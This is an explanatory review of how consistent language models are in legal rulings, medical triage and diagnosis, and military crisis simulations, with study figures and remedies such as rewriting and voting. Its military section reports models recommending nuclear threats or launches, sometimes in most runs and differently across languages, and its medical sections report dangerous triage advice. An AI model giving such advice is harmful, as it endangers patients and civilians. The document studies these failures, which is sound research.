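The damages cap is a better argument for discretion. Rules can produce results that seem unjust in particular cases, and judges who resist them may help the law to change. According to Posner and Saran, fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. The Kansas court struck down its cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment, because it violated the right to a jury trial. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the experiment called for it. Courts with such judges would be more predictable but might be slower to notice when a rule needs changing.

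However, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, point out that judges take oaths to put aside their feelings about the people before them. Hidden discretion is also hard to challenge. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their reasons, so a real defendant could not have appealed on that ground. The two Wyoming judges who refused to apply the Kansas cap openly relied on a public policy exception, and a higher court could have reviewed that reasoning.

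Research on bail in New York gives formalists some further support. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also weighed the seriousness of the crime and public safety. *Judge AI* cites a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that a program predicting this risk could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The program was not a language model. Posner and Saran reply that few important legal questions depend on one measurable risk.

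Paar (2026) objects to AI judges on different grounds, arguing that AI lacks the social skills to establish facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify a decision. The two experiments do not test fact-finding, because the facts in both files were already settled. GPT-5's results are evidence against the claim about legal skill, at least in a dispute as well defined as this one. Posner and Saran also found its written reasons clear and accurate in every run, but Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are what led to its decision. The same doubt applies to human opinions, since the judges did not mention sympathy.

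Posner and Saran suggest that AI could settle low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. For close calls, Posner said in the lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Such a system would need a way to tell close calls from mechanical cases, and specialists can disagree about which are which. Klerman and Spamann designed the South Dakota version to have one correct answer, but Posner and Saran, working from the same papers, think it may have two.

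## Trials with patients and studies of hospital records

In the experiments on judges, the facts were settled before anyone made a decision. Medical vignettes are similar, because the writer has already picked out the relevant symptoms and put them in order, which is much of a doctor's work. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that models do well with cases in this form but may not help when the information is incomplete or unstructured. Real patients choose their own words, leave out facts, answer follow-up questions and sometimes ignore the advice. Trials with people and studies of hospital records include some of these complications, but this makes it harder to tell why an answer changed.

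### A randomized trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to respond to one or two of ten written scenarios as if they were the patient. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice.

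The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

For comparison, the researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario.

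| Model | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often but named a relevant condition more often. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of a little under half. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

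Random assignment makes this comparison strong, because participants did not choose whether to use a chatbot. But they weren't ill, and they were given written symptoms, whereas a sick person has to notice them. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

### Where the right answers were lost

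On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario and in about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 percentage points less often than the models did in those conversations.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

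The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, the model focused too heavily on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Thirty conversations are too few to determine precisely how much each problem contributed to the 26 points, but incomplete messages were more common than these errors.

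The second loss is harder to attribute to the participants or the models alone. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. People without medical training have little basis for choosing between plausible conditions, and the models' answers did not make the choice clear enough. The scoring may also exaggerate the loss, because an answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, and a model answering alone may have listed more conditions.

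The models' own errors accounted for more of the wrong answers about the level of care. The models were wrong in 43.7% of cases when working alone, and participants using them did only about 12 percentage points worse. With Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant.

### Two messages about a headache

In the most striking pair of conversations, two participants described the same case of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

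Only the participant who got the right advice said that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a warning sign of a bleed, so the messages differed in more than wording, although Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice in response to very similar messages. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the symptoms in both messages can also indicate meningitis.

Each message also received only one reply, so variation between runs could have caused some or all of the difference. The conversations are public, so researchers could test this by submitting both messages many times, then again after adding the sudden onset to the message that lacked it.

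Replacing the participants with a model would have hidden much of the problem. When GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' scores for identifying conditions were also unrelated to real participants' scores on the same scenarios. Fraile Navarro and colleagues proposed retesting triage with scripted patient answers. That would show whether a model asks good questions, but not what real people would leave out.

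### Records of 39,375 emergency patients

Hospital records cover many more cases than a trial can. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, used records of 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department between June 2024 and July 2025. Physicians had assigned each patient an Emergency Severity Index level at the time. The researchers turned the records into short English descriptions and asked seven models for a triage level, a referral clinic and a prediction of whether the patient needed admission.

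They measured agreement on triage levels with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of patients whom the physician put at level *i* and the model at level *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them used each level. A disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A model that put every patient at level 3 would often match the physician, but its kappa would be 0.

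| Model | Same level as physician | Weighted kappa | Average shift toward more urgent care (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.467 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.304 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 0.261 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | 0.15 |

The paper's abstract reports about the same kappa for Claude as for DeepSeek, but the detailed results give the lower figure shown here. The researchers excluded answers in an unusable format, including 9.6% of DeepSeek's. If those counted as disagreements, DeepSeek would match the physicians in about 54% of cases, still the highest rate.

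All seven models over-triaged on average, but their admission errors went in different directions. Qwen recommended admitting about 79% of the patients whom physicians had admitted, but also about 43% of those they had sent home. GPT-5 Instant recommended admitting fewer than 25% of the admitted patients, although its triage levels were slightly too urgent on average. A hospital that checked only the triage levels would have missed this more dangerous error.

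A model can disagree with the physician without being mistaken. The physicians could see the patients, while the models had only written records, sometimes without vital signs. Lee and colleagues also warn that triage levels in hospital records can be wrong, because they reflect a nurse's first assessment.

Nedos and colleagues used one fixed prompt and reported no repeated runs, so their results do not measure consistency. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested consistency in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, using records of 16,107 adults who had walked into a German emergency department. They found that repeated answers varied substantially in 23% of cases. Agreement with the levels assigned by nurses ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.18 to 0.75.

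### How often triage staff disagree

Nurses and physicians do not always agree on triage levels either. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports a weighted kappa of 0.70 between the two groups. It also cites a 1998 Boston study in which researchers and triage nurses chose the same level for 77% of patients and were one level apart for 22%.

Agreement is similar or slightly higher in tests on written cases. *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* reports agreement of 0.78, on a related scale, among 69 Swiss nurses who each triaged 30 cases. *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system* reports 0.82 for nurses who triaged written cases about children. For children's triage more generally, the review *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*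 reports 0.75 between nurses and 0.78 between physicians.

*The German Version of the Manchester Triage System and Its Quality Criteria* reports the highest agreement. An expert and the nursing staff agreed in 97% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.95. Staff using the Manchester system follow flowcharts, which probably leaves less room for judgment.

Most of these figures fall between 0.70 and 0.82, well above the 0.47 of the best model in Greece. The best result in Germany, 0.75, is within the human range, but only a prompt that took the model through the triage decision step by step achieved it. The comparison is rough because the studies used different patients and somewhat different statistics. The Greek physicians also knew more than the models did, whereas everyone in the tests on written cases worked from the same information.

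These studies measure disagreement between people, so they are a fair comparison for a model's disagreement with a physician, but not for how often a model changes its answer when run again on the same record. Two nurses may disagree because they noticed different things about a patient, but a model rereading the same record has no new information to justify a different answer. A comparable test in people would give one nurse the same case twice, with enough time in between to forget it.

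### Google's chatbot in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to actual use because it tested a medical chatbot with real patients. Google built the chatbot, AMIE, on its Gemini 2.5 models. Patients with an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic described their problem to AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses, and the researchers sent the conversation to the patient's doctor or nurse practitioner. Another physician watched every conversation live.

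The researchers analysed the 98 patients who completed both the conversation and the appointment. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its full list included that diagnosis in 90%. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation.

The clinicians could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses, so their diagnoses were not independent of it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. AMIE's suggestions may have influenced some of these diagnoses and made its accuracy look higher. Accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the 46 cases where a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

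The study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without using AMIE, so it cannot show whether the chatbot improved care. It also cannot isolate the effect of wording, because each patient had a different problem and described it once. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a faster version of Gemini to reduce delays, so comparing the two halves would mix the effect of the model with differences between patients.

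The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. In Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, points out that such closely supervised conversations cannot show how safe the chatbot would be without a doctor watching.

### What field studies and experiments can each show

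The clinic study revealed problems that a vignette test would have missed. According to Hits Radio, a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had mentioned a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read the conversation before the visit. The researchers also had to exclude two people whose conversations turned out to be about pregnancy or mental health, although their charts gave a different reason for the visit.

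Using records of consecutive patients also avoids a weakness of tests like the one on ChatGPT Health, where the failure rate depended on which emergencies the researchers chose. The German study included every adult who walked in over about five months, so its results reflect that department's usual mix of complaints.

Each patient normally appears in hospital records once, with one description. If two patients with chest pain receive different advice, the cause could be their wording, their illness or chance. Experiments with counterfactual pairs and reruns can separate these explanations. Researchers can also combine the methods, as Lee and colleagues did when they changed race and sex in real triage records.

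The same approach would work for a chatbot already in use. Existing safety checks mostly judge each reply separately. For example, Brodeur and colleagues describe a chatbot called Mo, where a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. This can catch a dangerous reply, but it cannot show whether the next patient with the same symptoms would get different advice. A hospital could measure this by resubmitting stored conversations to the chatbot, both unchanged and reworded, and comparing the advice, without putting any patient at risk. It would need to keep the full prompt, including earlier messages and any records the system had added, and repeat the test after each model update.

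## Tested ways to make answers more consistent

If a hospital resubmitted stored conversations and found that wording changed the advice, it could change the text the model reads, combine several answers, send unstable cases to a person, or retrain or replace the model. Each of these remedies can reduce unwanted changes, but some also make a model less responsive to details that should change its answer.

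### One illness in three voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, compared several remedies on the same cases. They had a Gemini model retell each of 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices. The clinical voice reads like a doctor's note. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient talks about money and work. In the cultural voice, the patient talks about family and tradition and uses many metaphors. A separate automatic check confirmed that every original fact was present. Three physicians read 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered facts.

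Twelve openly available models answered 63.5% of cases correctly with the clinical voice, 54.6% with the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% with the cultural voice. All 12 were less accurate with both patient voices than with the clinical voice. The average drop was 9.6 percentage points, which means 26% more wrong answers.

One case describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become rude to customers, forgets words and can't manage his accounts. The correct diagnosis is Pick's disease, a dementia that affects behaviour and language early. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and eight of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations.

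Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom. The metaphor may have contributed to the wrong diagnosis, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the socioeconomic version led eight models to the same diagnosis without it. In that version, the man says plainly that he isn't seeing things, and the full original case follows his account.

### Length, age and added details

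The retellings differed in length and content as well as voice. The patient versions averaged 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical version. About half of the patient versions did not give the patient's age as a number, and most added a medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The researchers measured the gap again in groups of cases where these differences were smaller.

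| Cases | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All cases | 9.6 |
| Shorter half of the retellings | 9.4 |
| Longer half of the retellings | 9.8 |
| Age stated as a number in both patient versions | 8.5 |
| At most one relevant addition in each patient version | 9.4 |
| Age stated and at most one relevant addition | 6.5 |

Length and added details made little difference, and missing ages explained a small part of the gap. In 84 socioeconomic retellings, the original case appeared word for word after the patient's account. The gap in these retellings was still 6.8 points, so missing facts cannot explain it.

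The study did not include a neutral paraphrase of similar length as a control. In Yang and colleagues' work, most of the apparent effects disappeared with that control. The patient versions were also in the first person, and the Gemini model wrote them at a higher temperature. The results show that these models do worse with accounts like these, but they don't show that the voice alone is the cause.

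### Instructions, rewriting and forms

The remedies changed the gap by very different amounts. The table gives averages for 11 models and excludes the twelfth, a medical model, because it rarely produced usable rewrites.

| Method | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patient voices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
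| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reasoning plus instruction | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Fixed data form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewriting as a clinical note | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

The instruction was to ignore the patient's way of speaking, health literacy and cultural framing. By itself, it did not improve accuracy for the patient voices and narrowed the gap only by lowering accuracy for the clinical voice. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, it removed about a fifth of the gap.

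In rewriting, the model first turns the patient's account into a short clinical note, then answers from the note alone. This halved the gap. In the dementia case, the number of models that gave the right diagnosis rose from two to eight for the cultural version and from two to five for the socioeconomic one.

But patients with these voices would have done just as well with reasoning plus the instruction. Rewriting left a smaller gap because accuracy for the clinical voice was three points lower with rewriting than with reasoning plus the instruction. Rewriting followed by step-by-step reasoning might work better than either, but the researchers did not test it. Some of the benefit of rewriting also came from giving the model the exam's original question in the second step.

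The data form had fixed fields for details such as symptoms and test results. It closed the gap about as well as rewriting, but accuracy was 7.1 points lower overall and lower in all 11 models. The completed forms kept only about 75% of the facts. The form had no field for exposures or for remedies the patient had taken, and the prompt included an instruction to leave out home remedies. Some herbal products damage the liver or interact with medicines, so this method gained consistency partly by discarding details that can matter.

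Rewriting loses details too. The notes kept 96% of the facts from the clinical voice but only 84% and 81% from the patient voices. In 34% of the notes made from patient voices, the model also invented an exact age, typically about eight years off. It invented a vital sign, laboratory value or dose in 29% of notes from the socioeconomic voice and 19% from the cultural voice. Each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

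A doctor who saw only the note could not tell a real blood pressure reading from an invented one. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the patient's own words visible and allowing only values that appear in them.

The models had between 3 and 24 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Within that range, larger models did not have smaller gaps, but the study did not test the much larger models behind the leading chatbots.

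### Restating probabilities and following guidelines

Changing the text also worked better than an instruction in a test that included larger models. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and consumer rights, and described the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure. Across seven models, the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) differed between the two versions in 32.4% of comparisons. Nearly all these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of comparisons switched between yes and no.

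In a smaller test with three of the models, the two versions produced different recommendations 34.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% for reruns of the same version. Telling the models to use the underlying probabilities reduced the 34.2% rate to 22.8%. Stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure in every prompt reduced it to 6.7%.

This result follows partly from the method's design, because including both numbers in each prompt makes the two prompts nearly identical. The method is still useful, and unlike a form or a summary, it removes no information.

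Medical guidelines help only if the model applies them properly. In *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026), a one-week opioid prescription was the right choice in every case, but adding a two-week option made models choose it less often, even when they had the guidelines. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system that carries out a guideline step by step. It chose the right level of urgency in all ten runs for 47 of 50 cases, compared with 43 when the model read the guideline before answering. However, such a system can miss a warning sign that its guideline leaves out.

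### Majority voting

Another remedy is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and a model gives one of them with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance that this answer wins a vote of five is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

For *p* = 0.7, this is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%.

| Chance of the answer in one run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
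|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 55% | 59% | 65% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99% |

Voting makes a model's usual answer more common whether or not it is correct. If the model gives the correct answer in 30% of runs, a vote of five runs gives it only 16% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most problems in a set of hard science questions.

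Voting tends to improve accuracy on medical questions modestly on average. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues, 2026), a vote of five raised accuracy on 1,272 exam questions from 66.8% to 71.5% for a small Llama model and from 90.9% to 91.7% for a much larger one. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* reports that a vote of ten raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 46 to 52 out of 94 cases, but voting made no significant difference for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-4o.

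A majority vote across runs does not remove an influence that affects every run. Suppose a relative's remark lowers a model's chance of recommending emergency care from 70% to 30%, a difference of 40 percentage points. With a vote of five runs, the chances are 84% and 16%, a difference of 68 points. If the remark lowers the chance from 90% to 70%, voting reduces the difference from 20 points to about 15. Voting makes a framing effect worse when the framing changes which answer is more common.

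A vote among different models has limited value when they share mistakes, as they did on the hidden contract clauses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model and about 75% for the average model. The vote would therefore help someone who didn't know which model was best, although the researchers conclude that voting does not help.

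### Disagreement as a warning

A system can send cases with conflicting answers to a person instead of letting the majority decide. Nguyen Van and colleagues tested this with three copies of a model, each playing a different medical specialist. For Qwen3-32B, the three initial answers agreed on 81% of the exam questions, and 90% of those unanimous answers were correct. If a doctor reviewed only the questions where the copies disagreed, about 8% of all questions would still have a wrong answer that nobody checked.

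Showing each of the three copies a summary of all three analyses made their disagreement less useful as a warning of error. They then agreed on 97% of questions, but their final answers were no more accurate than a vote on the initial ones. A copy that alone had the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one 72% of the time, almost as often as a lone mistaken copy switched to the right one (76%).

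The researchers then compared two ways of choosing which 20% of the questions the system should skip. Its error rate on the remaining questions was 10.2% when it chose using the initial votes and 15.5% when it chose using the votes after consultation. The error rate was 16.7% when the system answered every question.

A system could also compare answers to several phrasings of the same question, which can reveal wording effects that reruns miss. All phrasings should use the same answer format, since requiring a single letter can itself change triage advice. If a person reviews each case where the answers differ, the workload depends on the phrasings chosen. Comparing Zhang and colleagues' success and failure versions would send about a third of questions to a person, while comparing the nine phrasings of insurance disputes would have sent almost all of the disputes.

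These checks leave the model's answers unchanged, so they do not make it less sensitive to important details. But they can affect the person who receives the case. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses than clinicians working without a model. Showing the conflicting answers and the reasons for them might work better than reporting only that the model was unsure.

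### Training on reworded cases

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different phrasings of a question. MedGemma-4B, a small model that reads medical images, answered "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" and "no" to "Is pleural fluid present?" for the same X-ray, although both questions are about fluid around the lungs. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) first trained the model only to answer such pairs consistently, and it learned to answer "yes" to every question.

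They then also rewarded correct answers. The flip rate on 158 chest X-ray questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second set of X-rays, the flip rate fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%.

Rewarding a model for correct answers requires questions with known answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model toward the answer it gives most often across different phrasings of a question. This improved both agreement across phrasings and performance on general language tasks, but it would reinforce the mistake when the most common answer is wrong.

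The clearest evidence that training can make a model less responsive to hints in general comes from Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They used four methods to train two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The training effect was usually strong when the hint came before the answer options, as in training, but when it came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence.

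These hints gave no reasons, so a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for following only the correct ones. In a hospital, though, a hint may be a referring doctor's opinion, which usually deserves some weight. A model trained to ignore every opinion would lose that information.

### Newer reasoning models

GPT-5's rulings did not vary in the experiment on judges, which suggests that better models may need fewer remedies. Some medical results also suggest this. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) measured how closely a model's answers agreed when prompts about medical images were worded differently, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. When the prompts included patients' histories, GPT-5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96. In another part of the test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 0.75, while two older open models scored 0.39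 and 0.05.

GPT-5, however, changed its recommendation in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, slightly more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini (29%). In *PSF-Med* (2026), rewording changed GPT-5-mini's answers on 19% of the hardest medical image questions and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 23%. The researchers had chosen those questions because many models changed their answers on them, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower.

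New models differ from old ones in many ways, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated it by switching reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and asking each mathematics, science and general knowledge question eight times. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% with reasoning off to 14% with reasoning on.

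But the remaining errors were harder to detect. On one set of questions, two wrong answers from the larger model matched 59% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. With more matching errors, voting is more likely to confirm a mistake, and checking for disagreement is less likely to reveal it.

### Details that should change the answer

Most of these studies measure whether answers stay the same when they should. *MamaBench* (2026) tests whether models change their diagnosis when a decisive detail requires it, using 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children. Models that got the first case right often kept the same diagnosis for the second, and even the best system failed on one pair in five. Giving the models relevant medical documents did not help in the standard setup, though a modified version reduced the problem somewhat.

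A remedy should pass both kinds of test. Singh and colleagues did not change decisive facts within a case, so their accuracy scores give only indirect evidence on this. A hospital could change such facts in its stored conversations. For example, it could replace a headache that built up over days with one that began suddenly, and check that the advice becomes more urgent.

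## What clinical and legal findings show about military decisions

Hospitals can test a chatbot on thousands of stored conversations, but armed forces have few real crises to test on, so researchers have used invented ones. Models gave inconsistent advice in these tests too, though the degree of inconsistency depended heavily on the model and the scenario. Almost none of the tests have correct answers to compare the advice against.

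### Free-form advice in a simulated crisis

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked each to recommend a course of action to the US president. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now out of date. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers ran this exercise 20 times.

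The answers were free text, so the researchers needed to measure how far two answers differed in meaning. They used BERTScore, a program that represents each token by numbers that depend on its context. It matches every token in one text with the most similar token in the other and combines the similarities into a single score *B*. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, and the inconsistency score is the average over all of them:

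$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\left[1-B(a_i,a_j)\right]$$

Identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts score about 1. To interpret the values in between, the researchers edited a set of answers to general questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and rearranging the sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as close as possible gave 0.37. The researchers treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning. All five models scored far above the values for rewording, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

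This comparison probably makes the models look more inconsistent than they were. The reference scores came from edited copies of a text, whereas a model writes each recommendation from scratch and can give the same advice in different words. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, yet both recommended going to the United Nations, talking to the other side and strengthening the fleet's defences. However, one also recommended withdrawing a destroyer for repairs, while the other recommended authorising crews to use flares and sound cannons against militia boats.

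All five models gave more consistent answers when the story continued with a specific incident, in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses than a general crisis does. This fits the medical results, where loosely defined decisions also varied more. But the longer prompt also included the model's own earlier advice, identical in every run, which may have made the answers more alike.

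The researchers also wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and ran them at temperature zero. For most models, the answers varied about as much as when the original prompt was repeated at a temperature of 0.2, and much less than at 1. The answers varied more when the researchers changed the crisis, the country or the adviser's role, but such changes can justify different advice.

### Nuclear threats that appear in some runs

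A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 151 scenarios about nuclear policy with fixed response options. In 76 of them, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. It could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the countries in the scenarios and asked each resulting question five times.

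A model's five answers all matched on 43% of these escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The researchers shuffled the options before each run, so the prompts were not quite identical, but models chose each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time, which suggests that order had only a small effect.

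The same models were far more consistent on whether a country should build nuclear weapons. All five answers matched on 99% of those questions, and the shared answer was almost always not to build them.

The country that models advised had a larger effect on their answers than the framing did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Telling the models that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points in three models and had no significant effect in the others.

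Both changes are relevant, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a threat to a state's survival is a reason to consider stronger action. The disagreement between runs is harder to justify, because only the order of the options changed. Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, who might disagree just as much.

Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. DeepSeek recommended nuclear use inconsistently. In 78% of the cases where it did so, other runs of the same question gave a non-nuclear answer, so an official who asked only once could easily have received different advice.

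### One decision in four languages

Allied forces may put the same question to a model in different languages. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a board game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The model advised the nuclear-armed country in the final round, when a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt told the model that the country's leaders expected to win. The table shows how often some of the models recommended a launch, with 30 runs per language.

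| Model | Armed country's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | Winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

The paper emphasises the restraining effect of Japanese, but French and Portuguese raised Gemini's launch rate to 100%. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and position.

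Touchent then told Claude Sonnet, in the version where its country was already winning, to reason only in a particular language. With the English prompt, it launched in 40% of runs without this instruction, 93% when told to reason in English, and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent attributes the difference between the last two rates to the language of reasoning. But adding the instruction to reason in English changed the launch rate about as much as switching the instructed language from English to Japanese, although the instruction contained nothing about the game.

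Other simulations have varied the framing within one language. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a tournament of simulated nuclear crises, Claude won every open-ended game but only 33% of those with a deadline. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and a framing based on law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation.

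In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models usually took more risk when geopolitical outcomes were framed as losses instead of gains, but they chose the most aggressive option only once in over 700 decisions. These results show that models respond to framing, but some of those responses may be justified, because a deadline or a legal claim can be a real reason to act differently.

### The same attack by different countries

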